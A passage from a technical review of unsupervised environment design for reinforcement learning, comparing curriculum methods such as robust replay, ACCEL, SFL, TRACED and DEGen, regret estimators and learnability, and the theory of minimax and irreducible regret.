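Jiang and colleagues trained agents in mazes for 250 million steps with each method. Well before the end of training, agents from both versions of replay outperformed PAIRED agents trained for 3 billion steps. After the same number of policy updates, agents trained with the robust version transferred significantly better than those trained with the original. They had learned to approximately follow the right-hand wall, a strategy that works in many mazes.

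The second test was a car-racing game where the agent sees only pixels. The training tracks were closed curves with up to 12 control points. The test tracks were 20 replicas of Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate for 12 points to describe. Robust replay had the highest average score. It beat the original version with only half as many policy updates, and it beat a leading agent for the game that had trained for over 400 times as many steps.

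PAIRED did worse than domain randomization here. Its generator produced tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, and these tracks became simpler as training went on. The protagonist learned habits that failed even on easy tracks. The performance gap between the two agents was a poor estimate of the protagonist's regret, so the generator was rewarded without finding the protagonist's weaknesses. Adding a store of high-regret levels to PAIRED improved its results significantly, but they remained worse than domain randomization's.

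Training on random levels was a stronger baseline in the racing game than in the mazes. The racing game gives rewards all along the track, while a maze gives a reward only at the goal, so an agent can learn something from almost any track. Random curves also sometimes contain the sharp turns of real circuits.

### ACCEL

Replay can only keep what the random generator finds. If a maze needs dozens of walls in the right places, random drawing will rarely produce one that is hard but solvable. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, builds on the stored levels instead. It follows the same steps as robust replay, with an addition after each replayed level:

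1. Make a few small changes to the level, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal.
2. Let the agent play the changed level without learning from it, and estimate the regret.
3. Store the changed level if its regret is high enough.

ACCEL relies on the assumption that a small change to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. This can fail, for example when a single extra wall closes the only route to the goal and reduces the true regret to zero. ACCEL only needs some of the changes to produce high-regret levels, because it discards the rest.

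In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms. Its agents solved nearly all attempts in the human-designed mazes, compared with less than 80% for robust replay. Both figures average only the middle half of the results. ACCEL's agents also solved 53% of mazes measuring 51 by 51 tiles, where an episode can last over 5,000 steps. Robust replay's agents solved 25% of these, and the other methods failed.

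The difference was larger for a simulated two-legged robot that walks over obstacles. With eight adjustable terrain settings, ACCEL's agents reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times the score of agents trained with the next best method, robust replay. The next table shows the share of test episodes that agents solved after training with five terrain settings, averaged over ten training runs. ALP-GMM is an earlier method that chooses terrain by how fast the agent is learning.

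| Test terrain | Robust replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | **44%** |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | **61%** |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | **73%** |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | **12%** |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | **65%** |
| Extremely challenging mixtures | 1% | 2% | **12%** |

These figures are good evidence for editing levels, but not for regret itself, because robust replay and ACCEL rank levels by the same estimate of regret. Parker-Holder and colleagues separated the effects of ACCEL's features by adding them to replay one at a time. Editing levels improved the results in both tasks, and starting from simple levels mattered more for walking than for mazes.

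The ACCEL paper also compares ACCEL with POET, a method that evolves many terrains and agents together and uses a minimax adversary with hand-set limits on difficulty. ACCEL produced terrain of similar difficulty with one agent and far less experience, though the paper gives the amount as under 0.05% of POET's in one place and under 0.5% in another. Each POET agent specializes in its own terrain, while ACCEL trains generalists. On six terrains modelled on ones POET had solved, ACCEL's ten agents rarely succeeded, though nine of them solved at least one terrain once in 100 attempts.

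### Newer comparisons

In 2026, these methods serve mainly as baselines. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, reran domain randomization, replay and ACCEL to compare them with a new method called PATH. In PATH, the designer specifies which changes make a level harder, such as adding walls. Training follows many paths from easy levels to hard ones and moves to the next level on a path only after the agent has mastered the current one. In a second phase, PATH trains more on the paths where estimated regret is high.

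| Method | Random mazes solved | Random walking terrains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 95.0% | 1% |
| Prioritized level replay | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | **99.4%** | **11%** |

Domain randomization leaves little room for improvement on random mazes. The methods differ more on ten difficult human-designed mazes, where PATH solved up to 98% on average and both replay and ACCEL solved about 80%. ACCEL also looked nearly perfect on these mazes when Liu and Chen averaged only the middle half of the results. That measure excludes the worst quarter of results, which makes it an odd choice when the aim is to avoid large failures.

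PATH's maze results provide little evidence for regret, because training ended before the second phase began. Its agents beat ACCEL's by training on levels ordered from easy to hard, with paths chosen at random. ACCEL also starts with empty rooms and gradually adds walls, so some of its earlier success may have come from the order of the levels. The walking task provides more evidence for regret. There, PATH switched to its second phase after 8,000 updates. Agents that stayed in the random phase stopped improving in tests such as the one with pits, while those that switched learned to solve harder terrain.

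Some newer systems also keep the replay machinery but no longer use regret. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write program code for new levels of Craftax, a survival game with a large, varied world. Their method ranks stored levels for replay by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level, so it favours levels that the agent solves about half the time. Mitsides and colleagues report an average return 17% above the strongest baseline's, and some success in late-game fights that agents from earlier methods never won. Because they also changed how the levels are made, the gain doesn't isolate the effect of using learnability instead of regret.

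Most of these experiments measure how often agents succeed in new levels, whereas a minimax regret policy is defined by keeping its largest regret over the designer's list of levels as small as possible. An agent can transfer well on average and still have large regret in some level. Jiang and colleagues came closer to testing worst-case performance when they looked at each racing agent's lowest return, which tended to be higher with robust replay.

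### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust replay and ACCEL all assume that training has reached an equilibrium, which Jiang and colleagues say they can't guarantee. The guarantees also cover only the levels that the designer's settings can produce, and they depend on regret itself rather than an estimate of it.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that the theory behind PAIRED describes a different game from the one used in training. The theory assumes that the agent can mix policies from a finite list in any proportion, but in practice gradient training adjusts the parameters of one neural network while another network generates the levels. The objective is neither convex in the agent's parameters nor concave in the generator's, so the standard theorems about zero-sum games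 don't apply. Monette and colleagues consider convergence to an equilibrium unlikely under these conditions.

Their remedy is to replace the generator network with a plain list of N levels. The adversary's strategy is a vector y that holds a probability for each level. Training looks for

min over x of max over y of [Σ yᵢ G(πₓ; θᵢ) + αH(y)],

where x stands for the agent's parameters and H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of y, which is highest when all levels are equally likely. The number α sets how strongly the adversary should spread its choices. At each step, the program estimates the regret in every level, moves y a little towards the levels with high regret, and updates the agent on levels drawn from y. The adversary's learning rate is much larger than the agent's, so y can stay close to its best reply while the policy slowly changes.

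The entropy term makes that best reply unique and keeps it from changing abruptly. If we ignore the lower limit on probabilities described below, the best reply gives each level a probability proportional to exp(G/α). In the table, an adversary without the term responds to policy A with level 2 alone, so the agent switches to B. With α = 1, the adversary responds to A with 12% level 1 and 88% level 2, which makes C the agent's best policy. The players may still swing between A and C if they take large steps, but they no longer skip C, the policy they need.

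#### What the theorem requires and delivers

Monette and colleagues prove that this procedure finds an approximately stationary policy under these conditions:

- The list of levels and the length of an episode are finite, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The agent keeps a minimum amount of randomness in its actions, and its action probabilities change smoothly with the network's parameters.
- The adversary gives every level at least some fixed minimum probability.
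- The adversary's payoff is the agent's regret or its negative return, so the game is zero-sum apart from the entropy term.

A policy is approximately stationary if the slope of the objective, when the adversary plays its best reply, is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε. Small changes to the network's parameters then reduce the objective at most very slowly. This is a far weaker condition than having the smallest possible worst-case regret. An agent that almost never finds the goal can be approximately stationary, because small changes to its network hardly affect its score.

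The entropy term is a smaller problem. Without the minimum probabilities, it adds at most α log N to the worst-case regret, or 0.083 for 4,000 levels and α = 0.01. The policy would therefore be close to minimax regret if training found the true minimum of the objective, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The theorem also guarantees only that one of the policies reached during training is approximately stationary, not that the final one is. Monette and colleagues leave a guarantee for the final policy to future work. Training could also take an enormous number of steps. One term in the upper limit on that number grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε can multiply the limit by 16. The limit also grows with the cube of a constant that, for long episodes, rises with the square of their length, so making episodes ten times longer can raise the limit about a millionfold. Training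 may be much faster in practice, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

#### The practical version

Monette and colleagues deliberately broke several of the conditions in their experiments because the results were better. They usually kept replacing low-scoring levels in the list with new ones, and they trained the agent with PPO, a standard algorithm, instead of the simple gradient steps in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't cover this version.

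The researchers could calculate regret exactly only in the mazes, where the shortest route gives the best score. There, the practical version with regret did better than earlier methods on new mazes with 60 walls. Its lead was clearest on the solvable mazes where each method did worst. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that training on regret improves the worst cases, and it comes from a task where the best score was known.

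In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks, the method beat earlier ones only when the adversary used learnability instead of a regret estimate. The best results in Craftax also came from a form of learnability, although an older method that used it did about as well. With learnability, the game is no longer zero-sum, so even the idealized version of the algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge.

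## Estimating regret when the best achievable score is unknown

Running an agent for a few episodes gives a fair estimate of its own score in a level, but regret also depends on the best achievable score. That is harder to get because it requires finding an optimal policy for the level. For a store of 4,000 levels, that means solving 4,000 reinforcement-learning problems, and methods such as replay and ACCEL keep replacing the levels. Most training programs therefore use a regret estimator, a number they can compute from a few episodes in the level.

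### Common estimators and their errors

#### An exact solver

In a few tasks, such as mazes, an ordinary search algorithm finds the best score, so the only error left in the regret estimate is noise in the agent's own score. If the agent solves a maze half the time, its success rate over ten episodes has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

#### A second agent

PAIRED estimates regret as the second agent's highest return minus the first agent's average return. This estimate is too low whenever the second agent falls short of the best possible score. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that this is likely in the levels that are hard for the first agent. Both agents train on the same levels, so an obstacle that is new to the first agent is also new to the second. In mazes where a locked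 door can block the route, PAIRED's generator had little incentive to build levels that require the key, and its agents did extremely poorly in test mazes that require it.

Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a coin toss decides the score in a level, 0 or 1, and no action affects it, so true regret is zero. If each agent plays four episodes, the second agent's highest return is 1 with probability 15/16, while the first agent averages 0.5, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44.

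#### Positive value loss

Many reinforcement-learning agents include a value function, a network that predicts how much return the agent will still collect. If V̂(o) is the prediction after observation o, the surprise at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(oₜ₊₁) − V̂(oₜ),

that is, the reward plus the new prediction minus the old one. Positive value loss (PVL) adds up the later surprises from each step, sets negative totals to zero, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

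PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count. The formula uses only an episode and the value function, with no estimate of the best score. An agent that always takes the same bad route and correctly predicts its score has no surprises, so its PVL is zero however good the other routes are. As Mead and colleagues note, PVL is high where the agent does better than expected, which makes it an odd measure for finding levels where the agent does badly.

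#### The highest return seen so far

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the agent's own record in the level, R_max, as the benchmark:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V̂(oₜ)).

The program has to store one number per level, the agent's highest return so far. This benchmark is too low until the agent has had a very good episode on that level, and it can be too high if that episode was lucky. MaxMC also assumes that the whole reward comes at the end. If an agent has already collected 5 of 10 possible points and correctly predicts the other 5, its regret is zero, but R_max − V̂ is 5.

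### A maze the agent has never solved

The next table compares four mazes with the reward that Dennis and colleagues used. An episode lasts at most 250 steps and the shortest route in each maze takes 50, so the best score is 0.82. The agent either takes this route or fails. The table's values are calculated with no discounting (γ = λ = 1) and a value function that correctly predicts the agent's average score until the episode ends. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.

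| Maze | Success rate | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, never solved | 0% | **0.82** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half mastered | 50% | 0.41 | 0.205 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Nearly mastered | 90% | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.09 |

In the maze the agent has never solved, every reward and every prediction is zero, so there are no surprises and R_max is zero too. An adversary using any of these estimates would rank even the nearly mastered maze above this one, although its true regret is only a tenth as large. A second agent would help only if it could solve the maze that the first agent hasn't.

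If the agent's failures look the same in the solvable maze and the impossible one, no formula can tell from those episodes alone which maze has a regret of 0.82 and which has a regret of zero. The designer needs outside information, such as a solver, or has to accept an error in one direction. A high regret estimate for both mazes would fill the training set with impossible levels, and an estimate of zero for both would make the adversary ignore the solvable one.

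In the mazes with some successes, MaxMC equals true regret, while PVL is 0.82 times learnability. Both results depend on accurate predictions, which a robot that sees only part of its surroundings may not have.

### What the estimators track in practice

In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues tested the estimators in JaxNav, a simulation they built of a wheeled robot crossing an 11-by-11-metre map. The robot knows its speed and the direction of the goal, but can detect walls only with a laser scanner. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way.

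The team ran the best agent trained with replay and MaxMC on random levels and picked 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the agent again and compared each level's scores with its success rate. In levels that some policy can always solve, regret falls as the success rate rises, so an accurate estimator should correlate negatively with success. Instead, the correlation was 0.61 for MaxMC and 0.51 for PVL. A variant that averages the size of all surprises, good or bad, had a correlation of only 0.07.

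Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. The robot sees so little that it can't predict its return well, and both formulas depend on that prediction. The levels in the stores are consistent with this explanation. The team averaged the figures in the next table over all of training. Learnability can't exceed 0.25.

| Levels in the store | Average success rate | Average learnability |
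|---|---|---|
| Replay with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| Replay with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

An agent that trains with ACCEL and MaxMC therefore spends most of its time on levels it already solves. This is strong evidence that the estimators select the wrong levels in JaxNav, but Rutherford and colleagues compared the estimates with success rates rather than computed regret. Regret also depends on speed and near-collisions, and a level the agent never solves may be impossible and so have zero regret. The correlations come from one agent in one task.

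### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. They define learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and give three reasons for the formula. First, p is the chance that an episode gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so the product resembles an expected improvement. Second, Tzannetos and colleagues had already derived the same product for two simple kinds of learner. Third, the product is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is.

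Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), repeats these steps:

1. Draw several thousand random levels and run the current agent in each, without learning.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the highest-scoring ones, 100 in JaxNav and 1,000 in the mazes.
3. Train on levels from this set for 50 to 100 updates, then start again. In the mazes, half of the training levels are random ones from outside the set.

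The extra episodes add little time on graphics processors that run thousands of simulations in parallel. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 98 for a version of ACCEL that learns only from stored levels. In a slow simulator, or on a real robot, these episodes could take longer than the training.

#### Testing on each agent's worst levels

To measure worst-case performance, Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 random levels, check that each is solvable, and run the agent ten times in each. They then take the α% of levels where it did worst. Because some levels end up in this group through bad luck, they run the agent in them again and report its average success rate. This measure is close to the conditional value at risk used in finance. If success is all that counts, it equals 100% minus the agent's average regret in those levels, because they are all solvable.

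SFL had the highest success rates on the worst levels in all four tasks, apart from a near tie with the solver-based method described below. The team shows these results only as curves, but also publishes counts comparing SFL with one other method at a time. Adding up those counts gives the number of levels, out of 10,000, that each method solved at least 90% of the time, averaged over training runs. Replay and ACCEL use MaxMC here.

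| Method | Mazes | One robot | Four robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 9,643 | 9,386 | 7,096 |
| Replay | 9,820 | 9,625 | 6,843 |
| ACCEL | 9,836 | 9,459 | 4,943 |
| SFL | **9,864** | 9,797 | **8,284** |
| True regret | – | **9,835** | – |

In the mazes, SFL led replay and ACCEL by only a few dozen levels and domain randomization by about 220, so an average over all 10,000 levels hides most of the difference. With four robots, the two methods that rely on MaxMC did worse than training on random levels. In XLand-Minigrid, the fourth task, SFL beat replay and domain randomization.

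The method in the last row scores levels by 1 − p and draws only levels that a solver has confirmed are solvable, so its score is close to true regret. It did about as well as SFL on the worst levels and solved slightly more levels reliably. Learnability therefore beat bad estimates of regret in this task, but not regret itself. Scoring levels by 1 − p without the check worked badly, because impossible levels always got the highest score.

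SFL solved 28 of the 10,000 one-robot levels less than about a tenth of the time, and domain randomization did as badly in 27 of them. Agents trained on true regret solved 27 of the 28 at least 90% of the time. One would expect this if SFL never selects a level without a success. But the agents trained on true regret nearly always failed in 37 levels, and SFL reliably solved 36 of those.

#### How much the exact formula matters

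Replacing MaxMC with learnability improved both replay and ACCEL with the rest of each method unchanged, which supports the claim that the score was at fault. The exact curve relating learnability to success rate matters less. In JaxNav, a score that peaked at a success rate of 60% did slightly better than the usual peak at 50%, but a peak at 99% did badly. Sampling uniformly from all levels with some successes and some failures was worse than SFL, but it still beat replay and ACCEL in JaxNav and replay in XLand-Minigrid.

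One variant scored each level 1 − p if it had at least one success and zero otherwise. This is about as close to regret as one can get without a solver. The variant matched SFL in JaxNav but did clearly worse in XLand-Minigrid.

### Whether learnability keeps the guarantee

Rutherford and colleagues claim no theoretical result for SFL, and a simple calculation shows that the minimax regret guarantee doesn't carry over. In a solvable level where success scores 1 and failure scores 0, regret is 1 − p, so

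learnability = p × regret.

The factor p makes learnability low on the levels that the agent fails most often. A level that the agent solves 1% of the time has a regret of 0.99 but a learnability of 0.0099. Learnability is the same for a level that it solves 99% of the time, where regret is only 0.01.

Suppose there are two levels, and the agent always solves the first and never solves the second. Learnability is zero in both, so an adversary rewarded for learnability gets the same reward from either. If the adversary always chooses the first level, the agent can't improve its score there. Neither side gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, even though the agent's largest regret is 1 and a better policy might solve both levels. An adversary rewarded for true regret would switch to the second level.

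A weaker guarantee does hold. If learnability is at most ε and the agent succeeds at least half the time in every level, its regret is at most 2ε in every level, because regret is learnability divided by the success rate p. With ε = 0.01, for example, regret is at most 0.02. But the designer would have to establish the minimum success rate by other means, and the levels where the agent falls below it are the ones a worst-case guarantee is meant to cover.

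Learnability can also be high where there is no regret. In the level with the coin toss, p is 0.5 whatever the agent does, so learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 and an adversary could select that level forever. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, they suggest using the variance of the agent's rewards when it plays the same level several times, but luck can also keep that variance high when there is no regret.

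### TRACED

Other researchers have tried to repair the regret estimate. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from a formula that splits the regret of a single action into three parts: the error in the estimated best value, the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the chosen one, and the difference in what follows. They argue that PVL covers only the first part. The third part also depends on how well the agent can predict the effects of its actions, so they train a separate network to predict the next observation and add its average error over the episode:

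estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error).

They also prove that the prediction error is an upper bound on the part of the future difference that comes from mistaken predictions of the environment.

This link to regret is loose, because an upper bound can be large even when the quantity it bounds is zero. A robot on loose gravel may be unable to predict each bounce and still walk as well as possible, while a robot in a perfectly predictable maze may always take the wrong turn. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when transitions are highly random. PVL is also an imperfect stand-in for the first part, because it uses predictions of the current policy's return rather than the best possible return. The new term gives a score above zero to levels the agent has never solved if the agent mispredicts what happens there, but it also does this for impossible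 levels.

#### Transfer between levels

The second addition, Co-Learnability, measures whether training on one level helps on others. After the agent trains on a level, the program averages the drop in estimated regret across the levels it replays next. It multiplies this average by a weight β, adds the result to the level's own estimated regret, and ranks the levels by the total. The measure takes little compute but is crude, because all levels in the same training batch get the same credit, whichever of them caused the improvement. Cho and colleagues considered Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit, but found that they required too much computation.

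#### Results

TRACED is ACCEL with a different score, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the score. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents succeeded in 66% of attempts at 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust replay. Training took about 6% longer than with ACCEL. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust replay 65%, so TRACED about matched robust replay with half as many updates. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, TRACED's lead over ACCEL (27% to 20%) was small compared with the variation between runs.

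The next table shows the two additions separately. All results are averages over five training runs after 10,000 updates. The walking task has a maximum return of 300.

| Score | Mazes solved | Average return in walking |
|---|---|---|
| PVL alone (ACCEL) | 49% | 50 |
| PVL and Co-Learnability | 40% | 62 |
| PVL and prediction error | 65% | 78 |
| All three (TRACED) | **70%** | **90** |

Most of the gain comes from the prediction error. Co-Learnability alone made the maze results worse. When Cho and colleagues raised the weight α from 1 to 100, so that the ranking depended almost entirely on prediction error, the agents succeeded in only 7% of attempts. Prediction error evidently helps when combined with PVL but is a poor substitute for regret.

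The results also depend on when training stops. In a longer run with one agent per method, the success rates of both TRACED and ACCEL fluctuated after peaking. Cho and colleagues say this is why they report TRACED's results after 10,000 updates.

### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues derive their estimator from a lower bound on regret. Take a deterministic maze where success scores 1, and suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time from the start. In one episode it reaches a junction from which it succeeds 80% of the time, then takes a wrong turn and fails. Another policy could copy the moves to the junction and from there behave like the agent, for an expected score of 0.8. The best achievable score is therefore at least 0.8, and the agent's regret is at least 0.4. In general,

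regret ≥ max over n of [Σₖ<ₙ γᵏrₖ + γⁿV(sₙ)] − V(s₀),

where V(sₙ) is the agent's true expected return from the state it reached after n steps. The argument requires a deterministic level, since otherwise copying the moves might not lead to the same place.

In practice, the program has only the learned prediction V̂, and a single prediction that is too high raises the maximum. Mead and colleagues therefore look n steps ahead from each step t and compare the highest total along the way with the total at the end of those n steps:

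Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = max over m ≤ n of [Σₖ<ₘ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ + γᵐV̂(sₜ₊ₘ)] − [Σₖ<ₙ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ + γⁿV̂(sₜ₊ₙ)].

Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA) averages the estimate over different values of n with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, then over all steps of the episode. It is high when the agent reaches a promising position and then wastes it. In the example, once n is large enough to include the failure, the estimate from the start is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, while PVL is zero because the agent did worse than predicted. But 0.8 is twice the proven bound of 0.4. MNA is no longer a lower bound on regret because it subtracts the result of one failed episode instead of the agent's average.

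The value function can also assign a high value to an unsolvable maze, which gives the maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set MNA to zero in any level the agent has never solved. This brings back the error in the table of four mazes, where the solvable maze with a regret of 0.82 gets an estimate of zero. The trade-off is deliberate, and MNA improves the ranking only among levels the agent has solved at least once.

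#### Building the level while the agent explores

PAIRED's generator gets a single reward after building a whole maze, and that reward doesn't show which of its dozens of choices mattered. In Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the generator fills in squares only when they come into the agent's five-by-five field of view. PVL, MaxMC and MNA are all averages over steps, so DEGen can reward the generator at each step for the squares it has just placed. The generator also never has to learn about squares the agent didn't see. Agents trained with DEGen solved 96% of attempts in ordinary test mazes, compared with 34% for agents trained with a generator that used MNA but built the whole maze first.

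#### Results

The next table gives success rates on hand-designed tests, averaged over eight training runs. In the mazes with a key, the agent must fetch the key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Method and score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
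| Replay, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | **51%** |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | **96%** | **93%** | 49% |

The mazes with a key give the clearest evidence for MNA. Few random mazes require the key, and changing only the score to MNA raised replay's success rate to 84%, from 3% or 29% with the other scores. In Sokoban, switching from MaxMC to MNA cut ACCEL's success rate from 51% to 21%, which contradicts the paper's claim that MNA consistently improves existing methods. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC works better where most solvable random levels are already hard, so hard levels are easy to find.

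DEGen's advantage grows with the size of the maze, though not steadily. With training mazes of 17 by 17 squares, DEGen solved 78% and replay with MNA solved 77%. At 21 by 21, DEGen still solved 80%, while replay fell to 43% and ACCEL to 31%. DEGen takes longer to run, at almost 26 hours compared with about 7 for replay and 6 for ACCEL, because the program also has to train the generator. DEGen also needs a task where the program can work out which part of the level the agent is seeing, which is easy in a grid but hard in a three-dimensional game.

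These tests use a small number of human-designed levels, so unlike the tests in *No Regrets*, they don't measure how the agents do in each agent's worst levels.

### Choosing prompts for language models

The same problem arises when training a language model with rewards. A prompt corresponds to a level, an answer to an episode, and the answer's reward to the return. The regret for a prompt is the highest expected reward any policy could get for it, minus the model's average reward. For open-ended prompts, nobody knows that highest expected reward.

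*Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes eva, a method in which one part of the system writes new prompts and the other learns to answer them. Eva chooses which prompts to build on by sampling several answers to each and using the gap between the highest and lowest reward as a stand-in for regret.

The best sampled answer plays the same role as R_max in MaxMC, so the benchmark is too low when the model has never produced a good answer. Using the lowest reward in place of the average adds a second error. Suppose four sampled answers to a prompt all earn a reward of 2, but an answer worth 10 exists. The gap between the highest and lowest sampled rewards is 0, while the regret is 8. For another prompt, the rewards are 9, 9, 9 and 3, and 9 is the highest possible reward. The gap is 6, but the regret is only 1.5 if those four answers are typical.

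If answers are simply right or wrong, the gap is 1 when the sample contains both kinds and 0 otherwise. With n answers and a success rate of p, its expected value is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For two answers, this gap equals 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability. For four answers, it is 0.875 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.04 at both 1% and 99%. The gap is therefore closer to learnability than to regret, and the counterexample with two levels also applies to it. In open-ended tasks, the rewards usually come from another model, so a large gap may reflect that model's mistakes.

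*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) later applied learnability explicitly to reasoning problems, favouring questions that the language model answers correctly only some of the time. When a question has a checkable answer, the best possible reward is 1, so a designer could calculate true regret as 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate, without solving the question first. But a question the model never answers correctly may have a wrong answer key, so the highest-regret questions could include faulty ones, much as impossible levels got the highest scores in JaxNav.

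## Regret that no policy can remove

If the agent in the table of policies A, B and C could see its level, it could follow A in level 1 and B in level 2 and have no regret. While the level is hidden, the agent's largest expected regret can't fall below about 1.11, however long it trains. This remaining regret is called irreducible regret, and it can cause two problems for regret training. The adversary can keep choosing levels where the agent has nothing left to learn, and its choice of levels can teach the agent the wrong probabilities for facts it can't see.

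### Splitting regret into two parts

The irreducible regret of a distribution of levels is the lowest average regret that any single policy can have on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any policy π and any distribution Λ,

average regret of π = [highest average score of any policy − average score of π] + irreducible regret of Λ.

As proved earlier, average regret is a constant minus average score, so the constant cancels when we subtract the lowest average regret from π's. The difference is how far π's average score falls short of the best policy's. For example, when both levels are equally likely, C's average regret of 1.15 consists of a shortfall of 0.15 from A, which training can remove, and a remaining 1 that no policy can remove.

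Irreducible regret depends on how common each level is. The last column of the next table is for the mixture of A and C that minimizes the largest regret.

| Probability of level 1 | Best single policy | Irreducible regret | Shortfall of the minimax regret mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | B | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4/9 | A or C | **1.11** | 0 |
| 0.5 | A | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 1.11 |

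*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier version of the same decomposition. It also proves the duality mentioned earlier, that the highest irreducible regret of any distribution equals the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is 1.11 here. An ideal regret adversary therefore ends up choosing the distribution with the most irreducible regret.

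Rewarding the adversary only for the removable part is a possible fix, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the resulting game has no equilibrium if two levels have no optimal policy in common. For any distribution the adversary chooses, the agent can respond with the best policy for it and reduce the removable part to zero. But no fixed policy can do this for every distribution, because all regret is removable when a distribution contains a single level, and no policy is optimal on both of those levels.

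According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent can avoid regret in a decision exactly when one action is best in every state consistent with its observations. For example, an agent that can't tell two mazes apart can avoid regret by going left if that is the best move in both.

### A weaker guarantee in deployment

Suppose training produces a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum, W. The policy's average regret in deployment is then at most W + ε, whatever the mix of levels, because an average can't exceed the maximum. By the decomposition, this average is the policy's shortfall from the best single policy plus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Therefore

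shortfall in deployment ≤ ε + [W − irreducible regret in deployment].

W is also the irreducible regret of the adversary's distribution, so the bracketed difference is the gap in irreducible regret between the levels the adversary settles on and the levels the agent meets later. If the agent can see the level, both terms in the bracket are zero and only ε is left.

In the table, the gap is the shortfall in the last column. The mixture reaches this limit exactly, with a regret of 1.11 in both levels. It gives up 0.11 of a possible 5 points if the two levels are equally common in deployment, but 1.11 of a possible 10 if deployment consists entirely of level 1, where one policy would be best every time. So the guarantee is weakest where hidden facts matter least. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap undermines the guarantee.

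### How learning stalls

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives a severe example that mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, where the agent must turn left or right without seeing which side the goal is on. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. An agent that turns at random averages 0 in each T-maze, so its regret is 1, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. In an ordinary maze the goal is worth at most 0.9, so even an agent that never finds it has a regret of at most 0.9.

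The adversary therefore gets more regret from the T-mazes, however badly the agent does in ordinary mazes. In equilibrium, it picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze. The agent then has a minimax regret policy but may be unable to solve any ordinary maze. For a deployment where one policy can solve every maze perfectly, the gap is 1, which exceeds the best available score, so the guarantee is empty.

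Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It occurs only if the agent can tell the neglected levels apart from the ones where it is stuck and could still improve in the neglected ones. Neither level in the table of A, B and C is neglected, because the adversary must use both to keep the agent's regret at 1.11.

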